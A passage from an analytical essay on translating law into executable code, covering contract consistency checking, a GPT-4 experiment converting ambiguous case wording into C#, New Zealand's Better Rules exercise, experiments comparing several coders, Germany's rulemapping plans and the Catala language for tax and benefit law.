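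The encoding starts with an assessment of whether the breach is serious enough to report. If it is, the organization notifies Singapore's data protection commission. It must then tell the people affected within three days, unless special circumstances prohibit this. If it's late, it must still tell them and also explain the delay to the commission. A schedule lists the kinds of data involved, such as information about children or a person's net worth. The developers have disabled many lines of the encoding, including everything under the schedule's heading, so the program doesn't run them.

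The L4 documentation doesn't report any defects in the Act. One section in its outline covers cases where the commission prohibits an organization from telling the people affected, which suggests the question of what happens if the organization has already told them. The organization and the commission can act in either order, and a list of yes-or-no conditions could easily miss this.

*Compliance through Model Checking*, a short note on a case study of the same Act, uses a method suited to such questions. It represents the rules as interacting *timed automata*, which are state machines with clocks. A model checker can then search the possible sequences of events for one in which somebody breaks a rule through no fault of their own. The note uses the case study to identify what a language for checking compliance would need.

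### Asking a solver whether a contract can work

In *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025) check company sale contracts for inconsistencies. These contracts suit a solver because they cover most legal questions themselves and exclude statutory law as far as possible. They are also long, and many people change them during negotiations, so clauses can easily become inconsistent with each other.

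Khoja and colleagues first rewrite the contract as standard blocks of structured English, each with a fixed logical meaning and blanks for details such as the price. Their tool, ContractCheck, turns the blocks into formulas and uses an SMT solver called Z3 to check whether each party could enforce each claim and whether the whole contract can be carried out. If the contract can be carried out, the solver returns a possible sequence of events. If some clauses can't all hold, it identifies the ones that clash. *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Legal Contracts using ContractCheck* (2022), which describes an earlier version, explains that a fully automatic tool seemed more likely to win over lawyers than one that needs the user to guide a proof.

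Khoja and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented warranty. The sale closes on day 28, and the buyer has 14 days, until day 42, to complain about a defect. The seller then has 28 days, until day 70, to fix it, and otherwise must pay damages within another 14 days, by day 84. But another clause limits warranty claims to 42 days after closing, which is day 70. A buyer who complains on the last permitted day could still be waiting for damages when the claim expires. If the buyer complains on the day of closing, the process ends by day 70, so someone who tests the contract only with a prompt buyer could miss the problem.

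Whether this is a real conflict depends on the meaning of "limited to 42 days". Khoja and colleagues treat it as the date after which the seller can refuse to perform. If it were only a deadline for complaints, the buyer's complaint on day 42 would be in time and the later dates wouldn't matter, though the contract would still give two different deadlines for complaints, day 42 and day 70. Khoja and colleagues translate existing contracts into blocks by hand, so somebody has to choose between these readings before the solver starts.

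The running example for ContractCheck is also fictitious, the sale of a pretzel bakery for €40,000. ContractCheck is then used to detect and explain inconsistencies in a longer, realistic sale agreement from the literature. This is better evidence that the method can handle contracts of practical size, but it doesn't show how many problems a solver would find in contracts that lawyers have checked and the parties have signed.

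### Can ambiguous wording run as C#?

Chivers and Curran (2024), in *Ambiguity is the last thing you need*, propose writing contracts in C#, a general-purpose programming language. They argue that some ambiguous phrasing "simply cannot run" once converted to code. If this were true, a drafter could find ambiguities just by trying to run the code.

Chivers and Curran gave the language model GPT-4 the judgments in 11 British cases about disputed wording. They asked it to summarize each case, extract the wording, convert it into C# and explain the ambiguity. They report output from the code for all 11 cases. They didn't convert cases about a missing term, such as a lease that doesn't cover whether a tenant who leaves early gets back rent paid in advance, because they assumed that the code wouldn't run.

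GPT-4 often wrote programs that produced a result without resolving the disputed question. In *Rainy Sky v Kookmin Bank*, ship buyers claimed that a bank's guarantee covered refunds if the shipbuilder became insolvent, and the bank disagreed. GPT-4's program takes the maximum refund, adds 7 percent interest and prints £28,499,690.96, although the guarantee was in dollars. The calculation does not depend on why the refund is due, so the program would print the same amount if the bank had won. Chivers and Curran nevertheless say that the output "aligns with the court's decision".

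In *BCCI v Ali*, an employee had signed away "all or any claims" against his employer, a corrupt bank, and later sought damages for the stigma of having worked there. The court had to decide whether the release covered claims he couldn't have known about. GPT-4 wrote a function to check whether the claims were foreseeable, but made it always return "true" and added a comment calling this a placeholder for the real logic. The program therefore outputs that the claims have been settled, whereas the court held that the release did not cover them.

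One program, for *Privacy International*, does have a blank that would stop it from running. The case concerned a law barring court challenges to a tribunal's decisions, and the parties disputed whether the bar covered decisions based on a legal error. The blank is for whether the Secretary of State has made an order allowing appeals. This is an ordinary fact for the user to enter, and entering it doesn't resolve the dispute about legal errors.

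Chivers and Curran also compare the programs' results with the courts' decisions and take agreement as a sign that executable contracts could spare judges some work. But GPT-4 had the judgments, so it could have used the court's answer when it wrote the code. The five matches, two partial matches and three opposite results they list also add up to ten, not the 11 they give as the total.

Some of the programs could still have helped a drafter who tested them properly. *MonSolar v Woden Park* involved a solar farm whose rent was supposed to follow inflation. Each year's rent was the previous year's rent multiplied by the current price index and divided by the index for 2013. GPT-4 coded the formula correctly and tested it once, with a rent of £1,000 and an index that rose from 100 to 105, which gives a reasonable £1,050. If the index reaches 110 the next year, the rent becomes £1,155 instead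 of the £1,100 that would match inflation. If prices then stop rising, the rent still goes up to £1,270.50, because the formula counts the earlier inflation again. The wording was unambiguous but mistaken, and the court corrected it. Using the program to calculate three years of rent before anyone signed the lease would have exposed the mistake.

GPT-4's program for *Arnold v Britton* includes a case in which two readings of a lease give different results. The lease required tenants to pay a share of the landlord's expenses and also mentioned a yearly sum of £90 that rose by 10 percent every three years. The tenants said this sum capped their share, while the landlord said it was a fixed charge. The program prints the amount due under each reading. With 20 percent tax, £2,000 of expenses and 91 homes, each tenant would owe £108 in 1974 under the landlord's reading and £21.98 under the tenants'.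 Most of the court agreed with the landlord, and Chivers and Curran count the output as a match because the yearly charge rises.

The ambiguity shows up here only because GPT-4 happened to include both calculations. If it had coded just the fixed charge, the program would have run just as well and printed only £108. Human coders can also choose one reading without recording the choice. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) looks for such choices in machine translations by comparing several models' versions of the same text.

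## Government rules-as-code projects and tests with several coders

When a government changes the rules for a benefit, several organisations usually have to translate the new text into code. A ministry, a local council and a software company may each do this separately and may resolve the same ambiguity differently. *Rules as code* is the practice of drafting or publishing official rules as executable code alongside the prose. Its supporters hope to replace these separate translations with a single official one, preferably written while the legislature can still fix the text.

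### New Zealand's Better Rules exercise

The New Zealand Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (March 2018) describes a three-week rules-as-code exercise held early that year with a core team of nine. Five came from the tax department (three specialists in business rules, a service designer and a legislative drafter) and two from the business ministry. The others were a drafter from the office that writes New Zealand's legislation and a software developer on loan from a private company.

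The team split into two groups, and each took an existing law that people found hard to implement. The Rates Rebate Act 1973 gives low-income homeowners up to $620 a year towards their local property tax. The Holidays Act guarantees employees four weeks of paid leave a year.

Both groups began with a *concept model*, a diagram of the people and things in the law and how they relate, such as "ratepayer pays rates". They then built a *decision model*, which starts with the main question to be decided under the law, such as how much rebate a person gets. It breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether the property is the person's usual home and whether a partner lives there too. The decision model doesn't put these questions in order, so the rebate group drew a separate flow diagram. Finally, the groups used the models to write new statutory wording, pseudocode (structured English for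 programmers) and a working program.

The clearest defect described in the lab's report is that the Holidays Act measures leave in weeks without clearly defining a week. This works for people with a standard Monday-to-Friday job. But suppose an employee alternates between a week of three ten-hour days and a week of five four-hour days, and takes a ten-hour day off. She has used a third of that week's work, a quarter of an average week if you count days, or two-fifths of an average week if you count hours. The lab notes that employers and employees have to agree on an answer when it isn't obvious, which makes the law expensive to comply with.

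The Rates Rebate Act combines the eligibility test with the calculation of the rebate, so every ratepayer is eligible, but for most of them the rebate is nil. A recent amendment also treats residents of retirement villages as ratepayers, presumably because the same calculation works for both. But residents deal with the village's owner instead of the council, and they provide different information. These are design problems, since the Act still gives a definite result.

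It's unclear how many of these defects the modelling revealed. The team had chosen the two Acts because of their known problems, and the lab describes most of the defects before it discusses the models. Modelling did lead to at least one new question. The form for each decision has a space for exceptions. On the form for approving leave, the group entered employees whose work pattern is unpredictable, then noted that they didn't know whether these employees should get a different result.

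### Errors in the Better Rules example

The Service Innovation Lab concluded that writing the statute, pseudocode and code together had kept them aligned, "eliminating translation errors". Its own example contradicts this. Here is how the draft statute and the program calculate the rebate:

```
Statute:  subsidy = income - base-rate / number of dependants x 10% x payment made
Program:  (household_income - base_rate) / (dependants_number * 0.1 * rate)
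```

The base rate is $15,000, and both "payment made" and "rate" mean the household's property tax. For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and a tax bill of $2,000, the statute gives minus $1,475,000 under the usual order of operations. Subtracting the base rate from the income first and then working from left to right gives $1,000,000, while the program gives $25.

The lab says it simplified the real formula, so the absurd amounts don't matter much. The more important problem is that the statute and the program disagree, even though one team wrote them side by side, and the lab's report doesn't mention this. The subsidy also rises with income in all three calculations, although the Act is meant to help people with low incomes. Running the program on one poor household and one rich one would have exposed this.

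The formula also divides by the number of dependants, so it gives no result for a household without any. Neither the statute nor the pseudocode covers this case. The program treats such a household as having one dependant, which according to a comment in the code is to avoid dividing by zero. A technical fix therefore decided how much these households would get, even though the team included two legislative drafters.

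Other differences are easier to miss. In the draft statute, a person is eligible "if" three conditions hold, but in the pseudocode it's "only if". Layman Allen had used separate symbols for the two in 1957. The decision model allows dependants related to the ratepayer by adoption or civil union, but the pseudocode mentions only blood and marriage. As printed, the program for retirement villages sets "has residential unit" to false just before checking whether it's true, so nobody could qualify.

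A case study in the same report gives better evidence that coding can reveal problems. Pia Andrews, who worked on the project, describes how her team coded the eligibility rules for about 18 benefits and tax credits for people having a child. The team worked from the legislation, then compared its rules with the agencies' websites. For many benefits, about 80 to 90 percent of the rules seemed to come directly from legislation. Some of the rest weren't explicitly in any statute, and the team inferred that they were agency policy. The team also found that "income" included child support for some benefits but not for others, and that the definition of "single" didn't make clear whether someone who is dating counts.

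The lab left open whether different people following its process would reach a similar result.

### Official code and its limits

Other governments soon started similar projects. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New South Wales translated its Community Gaming Regulation into code in 2020, and the state agency NSW Fair Trading built a compliance tool that uses the code. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018.

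The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) presented the idea to governments internationally. In Ma and Wilson's summary, it argued that official code means fewer people have to interpret and translate each rule, which helps the implementation match the original intent. The OECD expected governments to produce this code in one of three ways. A team from several disciplines could write it by hand, software could extract it using semantic technologies, or the government could publish an official model of the rules for others to convert into their own programming languages. Ma and Wilson thought the OECD had left open what form the code should take and how to implement the idea.

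An official translation into code would make decisions more consistent, but any mistake in it would spread to everyone who used it. If it were the only translation, there would be nothing to compare it with.

In a 2021 New Zealand report for the Brainbox Institute, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes support official code but argue that it should remain subordinate to the written law. They warn that if Parliament enacted code as legislation, it would weaken the courts and give the executive too much power. The New Zealand Law Foundation announced the report in *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021).

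Within that limit, Barraclough and his co-authors are enthusiastic about modelling law in code. Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future*, a press release about the report, says they want New Zealand to redraft its Resource Management Act with the Better Rules approach, so that computers can process as much of each application as possible. Some New Zealand laws already let agencies make decisions with automated systems, provided the systems are reasonably reliable. The report recommends that Parliament give more guidance on how to judge reliability, including whether a system interprets the law reliably. It also recommends a "sandbox" where government, companies, academics and civil society can build models of the law in public.

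### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Researchers in Australia have tested whether different people translate the same law into code in the same way. For *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to code sections of the Australian Copyright Act 1968 separately. The same researchers published a preliminary analysis, *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, in 2021.

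The experiment took two weeks in late 2020. In the first week, the assistants coded four exceptions that allow "fair dealing" with copyrighted works for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. They had up to seven and a half hours and couldn't talk to each other. In the second week, they coded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They first spent two hours together agreeing on the basic terms, then worked separately.

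They used Turnip, a language in which rules can have exceptions and can create obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A coder first defines *atoms*, which are named statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into rules. To compare two coders, Witt and colleagues divided the number of atoms they shared by the average number each had written. If one wrote 60 atoms and the other 40, and ten were the same, the similarity would be 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent. They did the same for rules. They then repeated the comparison after cleaning up the code, for example by standardizing names and tenses, removing words such as "the" and repairing rules that couldn't run. The averages for the three pairs of coders were:

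| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These figures are weak evidence of whether the coders understood the law differently, because the comparison is between strings of text. Two atoms with the same meaning but different names don't match. Turnip also lets coders write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and these wouldn't match either, although they always give the same result.

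The improvement in the second week is also hard to interpret. Coders who have just agreed on a list of names will use more of the same names. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that the two weeks can't be compared directly because the sections were different, and there were only three coders. Agreeing on terms beforehand makes it easier to combine several people's code into one program. But choosing the terms involves some interpretation, so coders who misread a phrase together will produce matching code.

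### Where the copyright coders differed

One cause of the low scores was that some coders divided the text more finely than others. For the same four sections, one wrote 47 atoms and another 106. One coder wrote the exception for "research or study" as a single atom, while another wrote eight atoms for details such as whether a lecturer had produced the work for a course. Witt and colleagues prefer the finer version because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. Still, a use that counts as either research or study meets the condition in both versions, so splitting the phrase doesn't by itself change the result.

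A difference over the word "shall" is more serious. The Act lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" when deciding whether a dealing for research or study is fair, such as its effect on the market for the work. Two coders wrote these as obligations. The third wrote a rule that, read literally, treats anyone deciding the question as having considered the matters. If a decision-maker ignores the effect on the market, the first two programs can register a breach, but the third treats that effect as having been considered.

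Only one coder's printed rule includes how much of the work the person copied, a difference that Witt and colleagues don't discuss. Another coder's rule has a label suggesting that it covers all five matters, paragraphs (a) to (e), but it leaves this one out. The two coders whose rules omit it may have put it in a separate rule, but a similarity score doesn't show whether a coder left something out or just gave it a different name.

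Witt and colleagues treat two coded versions of a section on rental rights as equally valid. The section gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule that grants the right and an exception that removes it for computer programs.

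These versions can give different results. In the logic Witt and colleagues describe, a rule applies only when somebody has established all its conditions. If nobody has established whether the work is a computer program, the first version doesn't grant the right, but the second does, because nothing has triggered the exception. The British Nationality Act group had faced a similar problem with "unless the contrary is shown". In practice a user would usually know whether a work is a computer program, but the choice between versions could matter a great deal when a fact is hard to prove.

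The coders did record some of their doubts. The project's convention was to put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needed human interpretation. One coder marked "reporting news" this way and added that the user should check the case law. This works well for vague terms, but not for an ambiguity that the coder hasn't noticed.

Burdon et al. (2024) suggest that coders adopt deliberate "mindset strategies", which separate computational, legal and regulatory approaches to the same text. They argue that this makes the interpretive choices in coding easier to see.

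### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy rule

Coders can also get the law wrong without realizing it. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a website that would tell users how the extract applied to them. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours and could use the internet.

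Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's debts, but the extract lists exceptions. These include debts for fraud and family support, and certain education debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose the extract because it combines a clear structure with a vague phrase. Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so somebody who owes medical bills and child support can get rid of the bills but still has to pay the support.

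The clear part caused serious mistakes. Several teams believed that people could escape their debts for fraud by taking out a student loan. When one participant questioned this, their partner agreed that it "doesn't seem right" but thought the text meant it. The absurd result should have made them look for another reading, but they trusted their first one over their doubts.

The computer scientists also paid little attention to how courts use the statute. They spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. One computer scientist looked up "dependents" and found the tax law definition, not realizing that bankruptcy law has its own.

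"Undue hardship" has two established interpretations, depending on where the court is. Most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying the loan, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. A website could ask where the user lives and explain which test applies. But the computer scientists who found these tests online left them out of their tools because they thought they should stick to the text.

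Most of the finished tools, including those from teams with a law student, gave incorrect legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. None of the participants recognized the errors in their own tools. These results are a problem for the common recommendation, made by both the Better Rules team and Witt and colleagues, that lawyers and programmers work together. Escher and colleagues found that the two professions approached the task so differently that they often failed to communicate.

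The experiment resembles a weekend hackathon more than a large government project, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with long schedules and big budgets. Closer collaboration between lawyers and programmers, as on the Catala projects, may work better.

The two experiments show that trained people can make different choices about the same text, and that people who misread a text may not discover their mistake by coding it. Neither experiment measured how often coders notice ambiguity. Researchers could measure this by giving several people a text with known ambiguities, counting how many each person records, and running all the finished programs on the same facts. Witt and colleagues tested their coders' rules only briefly, against a few decided cases.

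### Who chooses the reading?

If coders make such choices unknowingly, official code could transfer power from courts and legislatures to whoever writes it. Philip Leith argued in 1986 that rules become clear only after interpretation, and more recent critics ask who does the interpreting. McBride and Diver examine rules as code in *Research Study on Computational Law*, written for COHUBICOL, a research project on how computation affects law. They warn against treating legal rules as mere instructions to comply with, because this loses the procedures and arguments that make them law. Someone who disagrees with an official about a statute can ask a court to read it differently, but software applies one reading to everybody before anyone can object.

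Australia's "robodebt" system automatically compared government records and sent people demands to repay welfare money. Witt and colleagues report that legal errors in the system led to hundreds of thousands of false debts and a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

Australian courts can't tell coders in advance which reading of a law is right, because the constitution lets courts decide only cases about somebody's actual rights, duties or liabilities. Even when earlier cases have settled a point, slightly different facts in a new case can lead a court to change its interpretation.

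Supporters of rules as code can reply that this transfer of power has already happened. Agencies and software companies have to interpret a statute whenever they build a system to apply it, and they usually do so in private. The New Zealand team that coded benefits found rules on government websites that it couldn't find in the legislation. Publishing the code would at least let outsiders see which rules an agency uses and challenge them.

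This is a good argument for publishing code, but a weaker one for making it authoritative. A claimant who reads the code will see the coder's interpretation but may not realize that the statute allows another. Publication therefore helps most if the coder also records the alternatives and courts can still overrule the program. The Brainbox report's proposal to keep code subordinate to written law would protect the courts' power to overrule it.

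McBride and Diver don't reject computation in law altogether. They arrange its uses by increasing impact on the law, starting with labelling the structure of legal documents and then analysing draft rules, including checking their logic. Using code to find ambiguities in a bill gives coders little power, because the legislature still decides what to do about them, but using the same code to reject benefit claims gives coders much more.

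### Ambiguity that drafters want to keep

Another objection is that some uncertainty in legislation is intentional. Legislators can use a broad term to leave a decision to the courts, as Congress did with "undue hardship", or to let a law cover technology that doesn't exist yet. Witt and colleagues note that Australia's Copyright Act also contains deliberately incomplete lists of examples. If a coder treats such a list as complete, the program will ignore anything the drafter left for a court to add.

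A coder can avoid this by leaving such questions to the user, as the British Nationality Act group did. The Better Rules team recommended putting them as far down the decision model as possible, so that they don't make the more certain steps uncertain. Leaving these questions to the user preserves the delegation if the person answering has the authority and time to exercise judgment. Governments may also start to prefer rules that are easy to code. Witt and colleagues think that efforts to make legislation suitable for computers could encourage strict categories at the expense of discretion. They cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt to support the view that vague and discretionary provisions suit code less well than prescriptive ones.

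Political compromises that rely on ambiguous wording are harder to preserve. Suppose a town council is divided over whether well-off pensioners should get a rebate, and the draft gives it to "a resident who is over 65 or disabled and has a low income". Each side could vote for this wording, believing that a court will later agree with its reading. If a coder points out the ambiguity before the vote, the council may have to settle the dispute or abandon the rebate, which would leave poor pensioners with nothing.

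You could reply that the coder has only revealed a disagreement that would have come up anyway, after harming the first pensioner to be refused. The council could still keep the wording and leave the matter to the courts, but it would now do so knowingly. I think this reply is right for accidental ambiguities, which nobody had agreed to. It is weaker when the ambiguity was a compromise, since some agreements last only as long as nobody asks what they mean. In both cases, it is worse for the coder to pick one reading silently, because the council then loses either its compromise or its chance to correct a mistake without knowing it.

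### Germany's "Law as Code" program

Germany's digital ministry plans to test rules as code in both drafting and applying laws. In *Law as Code*, a set of slides from the ministry, Schmid describes the goal as a machine-readable version of official rules alongside the prose. He considers legal rules to be essentially algorithms, which programmers now have to reconstruct from the text with considerable losses.

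The pilots will use the Rulemapping method, which comes from SPRIND, the German federal agency for breakthrough innovation. With help from AI tools, a drafter or analyst turns a provision into a diagram that both people and computers can read. The legal result is at the top, with the conditions, their sub-conditions and any exceptions below it. The connections between conditions can mean "and", "and/or" or an exclusive "or". The person drawing the map therefore has to decide which kind of "or" the law means, as Allen required of drafters almost 70 years earlier.

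Mapping a law's conditions should help reveal ambiguities in how they combine, especially if the drafter makes the map before the law passes. But the mapmaker can still choose one reading without recording it, perhaps more easily if an AI tool suggests the map and the official sees only the finished diagram.

Schmid's slides don't explain how the maps should represent discretion. They limit automation to cases where the rule's logical structure permits it, which would leave at least some decisions to officials. SPRIND's *Law as Code* goes further by including discretionary powers among the things to represent in "structured, machine-executable form". A map could do this harmlessly by marking where an official has to decide. A map that also listed the factors to consider, as if the list were complete, would be more worrying.

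SPRIND wants the state to authorise the model and track its versions. It says that providing such a model "neither changes the law nor decides individual cases". Yet it also wants the state to determine, with binding effect, how computers should understand and apply the law. If a statute allows two readings and the binding model contains only one, the model effectively changes the law for anyone who would have benefited from the other, unless a court can still adopt that reading.

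Besides the pilots, the ministry plans to give federal departments a tool for building rulemaps, train drafters, write a guide and examine alternative methods. Neither Schmid nor SPRIND mentions keeping a record of the ambiguities, gaps and conflicts found while making the maps. SPRIND's version history would show when a map changed, but not an ambiguity that a drafter resolved before the first version was published.

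## Catala and the encoding of tax and benefit law

Catala is a programming language developed mainly at the French research institute Inria. The programmer copies a statute into the file and writes the code for each paragraph directly beneath it, so a reader can check the code against the text. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present the language as one for the parts of the law that work like calculations, such as income tax and family benefits, where officials seldom need to use judgment.

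Most programming languages make it awkward to write code in the same order as a statute. A statute usually states a general rule first and adds exceptions later, sometimes after several pages, while a programmer normally handles the special cases first and the general case last. Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* cites this difference as the reason some things get lost when people translate law into code.

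Catala handles the problem with *default logic*. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you learn more, but legal conclusions often change. If you know only that a woman sold her home in the United States, you might conclude that she can keep up to $250,000 of the gain tax-free. If you then learn that she files a joint return with her husband, the limit may be $500,000. A rule in default logic has a precondition, a list of exceptions and a conclusion. The conclusion holds if the precondition is true and no known fact triggers an exception.

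*Prioritized* default logic adds an order of precedence among rules. Sarah Lawsky argued in *A Logic for Statutes* that this version suits legislation best, and Merigoux and his co-authors built Catala on it. In the original logic, a program can work out the order while it runs. The Catala team tried this, found it nearly impossible to explain, and dropped it because every statute they had looked at, American or French, already fixes the order in its text. A Catala programmer therefore writes the order into the code by marking one definition as an exception to another.

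### How Catala evaluates a definition

A Catala program consists mostly of definitions, each of which gives a value to one quantity, such as the limit on the tax-free gain. A definition can have a condition and any number of exceptions. When the program needs the value, it first evaluates all the exceptions. What happens next depends on how many of them apply:

| Exceptions that apply | Condition of the general rule | Result |
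|---|---|---|
| One | not checked | the exception's value |
| None | true | the general rule's value |
| Two or more | not checked | conflict error, and the program stops |
| None | false | empty value |

An exception can have its own exceptions, which the program evaluates in the same way. If an exception comes out empty, the program treats it as not applying and returns to the rule it qualifies. If the main definition is empty too, there is no answer, and the program stops when it needs one.

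The results in the last two rows of the table can reveal a flaw in the law. Suppose a museum charges £10, with exceptions of £5 for students and £3 for people over 65. A 70-year-old student triggers both exceptions, so the program reports a conflict. The earlier licence rule has a gap because it omits 1 May. If the rule is coded as two definitions with conditions, the program gives an empty value for a licence issued that day.

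Either outcome can also come from a mistake in the code. Merigoux and colleagues write that a conflict indicates "either programmer error, or a fatal flaw in the law". The museum's rules might say on another page that visitors pay the lowest price they qualify for, in which case the programmer has left that rule out.

The conflict error can also miss an ambiguity or flag a text that is clear. The compiler doesn't require the programmer to rank two definitions that could clash, so the error appears only when somebody runs the program on facts that trigger both. Under the 2021 rules, it appears even if both exceptions give the same value. If students and pensioners both paid £5, the program would still stop with an error for a 70-year-old student, although the museum's text makes the price clear.

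Gaps are easier to miss, because if a programmer forgets an exception, the program applies the general rule without warning. For yes-or-no questions, Catala's answer is always "no" unless a rule makes it "yes". This would have hidden the gap that Layman Allen found in Jerome Hall's insanity rule. In Catala, a condition called "insane" would have been false for a defendant who understood his act but couldn't realize that it was wrong, as if Hall had decided the point.

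Catala's compiler catches circular rules before the program runs. It sorts the definitions so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and rejects the program if it can't. Merigoux and his co-authors had never encountered a circular reference in the law and assumed that one would indicate a modelling error. But the British benefit regulation on full-time work contains one, and Catala would have rejected a direct translation of that regulation.

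An ambiguous sentence won't necessarily cause any of these errors, because the program runs normally once the programmer has coded one complete and consistent reading. The team also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the step that translates Catala's exceptions into the constructs of ordinary programming languages. This took 3,500 lines and one person-month. The verification gives good reason to trust that the compiled program does what the Catala code specifies, but it doesn't test whether that code matches the statute.

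### Section 121 in Catala

The 2021 article uses section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code as its main example, because a lawyer working with the team considered it one of the hardest sections in the tax code. Subsection (a) lets people who sell their main home leave the gain out of their income if they owned the home and used it as their main residence for at least two of the previous five years. Subsection (b) then limits this in several ways:

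- Paragraph (1) caps the tax-free gain at $250,000.
- Paragraph (2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for a couple filing jointly if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and neither falls foul of paragraph (3).
- Paragraph (2)(B) covers other joint returns and adds together the limits that each spouse would have had if unmarried.
- Paragraph (3) withdraws the exclusion from anyone who has already used it for another sale in the past two years.
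- Paragraph (4) gives the $500,000 cap to some surviving spouses who sell within two years of the death.

In slightly simplified form, the code for the first two caps looks like this:

```
(b)(1)     definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A)  exception definition gain_cap
             under condition paragraph_A_applies
             consequence equals $500,000
```

Suppose Anna sells a home and makes a gain of $400,000. The results depend on her marriage and on how long her husband Ben has lived there:

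| Seller | Limit | Tax-free gain | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, unmarried, meets both tests | $250,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Anna and Ben, joint return, both meet both tests | $500,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Anna and Ben, joint return, but Ben moved in a year ago | $250,000 + $0 | $250,000 | $150,000 |

In the second row, exactly one exception applies, so its value replaces the general limit. If the programmer had left out the word "exception", both definitions would apply to the couple, and the program would stop with a conflict. This error would come entirely from the code, since the statute replaces $250,000 with $500,000. Forgetting paragraph (4) would be worse, because a widow entitled to the $500,000 limit would get $250,000 without the program reporting an error.

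Coding the section raised several questions that its wording doesn't answer, including whether the two years of ownership and the two years of use must overlap. Suppose a tenant lives in a house for two years, then buys it, lets it to someone else for two years and sells it. She meets both tests only if the periods can be separate. The programmer has to choose, because the program must use either one list of periods or two. The team used two lists, which Merigoux and colleagues describe as making explicit something implicit in subsection (a).

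Paragraph (4) depends on whether the couple met the conditions of paragraph (2)(A) just before the death, so the program has to apply (2)(A) to a date before the sale. The British Nationality Act group had run into a similar problem when they found that whether a man was someone's parent could depend on the date.

The team also had to decide how many days "2 years" meant, because Catala measured every duration in days at the time. They found the answer in a Treasury regulation that, by their account, makes a year 365 days throughout section 121, so they required 730 days of ownership and 730 days of use.

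This answer also matters for surviving spouses. Suppose a man dies on 1 June 2022 and his widow sells their home on 1 June 2024. By the calendar, she has sold within two years, but because February 2024 had a leap day, 730 days after the death is 31 May 2024. If the limit is 730 days, she is a day late and could lose up to $250,000 of her exclusion. When Monat and colleagues returned to this paragraph in 2024, they used calendar years. Merigoux worked on both articles, which imply different deadlines for the same sentence.

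In each case, the team settled the question with the help of lawyers or a regulation and didn't claim to have found a defect in the statute. But they had coded only about 15 percent of the section, up to paragraph (b)(4), and expected the rest to be "just a long tail of special cases". The ambiguous rule about prorating the limit, which Lawsky later analysed, is in the part they hadn't coded.

### A bug in the French family benefits simulator

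The team also coded French family benefits, which the state pays to households according to the number of their dependent children. The program first works out which children count, then calculates a base amount from the household's income and location. It adjusts this amount for children whose parents share custody or who are in the care of social services. Finally, it applies special rules to children at the age limit and to households just above an income threshold. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and from executive orders. The Catala version is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

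According to the article's abstract, this work uncovered a bug in the official implementation of the benefits. The bug was in the code for a government simulator, a website where people can estimate what they are owed. Under Article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, the income cap doesn't apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The statute was clear on this point, but the simulator's code left it out, so it could have shown a well-off family with one child in Martinique less than the law gave them.

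The team compared their program's results with the simulator's on some test cases and found no differences, presumably because none of the cases was a well-off overseas family with a single child. The website didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the team looked at its source code, which was public as part of a project called OpenFisca. They read the 365 lines of Python closely and noticed the missing exception. OpenFisca corrected it after they reported it.

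Coding the same law must have helped the team find the omission, since they already knew which exceptions to look for. But another reader could have found it by comparing the Python with the statute. The discovery also doesn't show that any family received the wrong amount, because the simulator only gives estimates.

### Rebuilding the housing benefit program

The Catala group next chose French housing benefits, whose official program they couldn't check by reading it. France spends about €18 billion a year on these benefits for more than 5.5 million recipients. There are six ways of calculating them and four formulas, built up through reforms since 1945. The CNAF, the national family benefits fund, calculates them with a system called CRISTAL, created around 1997, and with newer software from Oracle. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, explain that CRISTAL's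 code was public but unreadable, because it was written in the old business language COBOL with the help of a code-generating tool. The Oracle code wasn't public. The group therefore decided to write its own version from the law and use it to investigate the official one. Merigoux points out in *Experience report* that most earlier translations covered law that no government program had yet applied.

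The work exposed two errors in the published rules. One ministerial order gave an amount of €459 instead of €59.47, and another omitted a table of figures needed for the calculation. Coding a formula makes such errors easy to find because the programmer has to enter every number. The missing table is a gap, since the formula gives no result without it. The typing error is neither a gap nor an ambiguity, because the order gave a definite but wrong amount. The team reported both errors, and the government corrected them in an order of 29 July 2022. This is stronger evidence than most of the examples so far, because the government accepted that its own text was defective.

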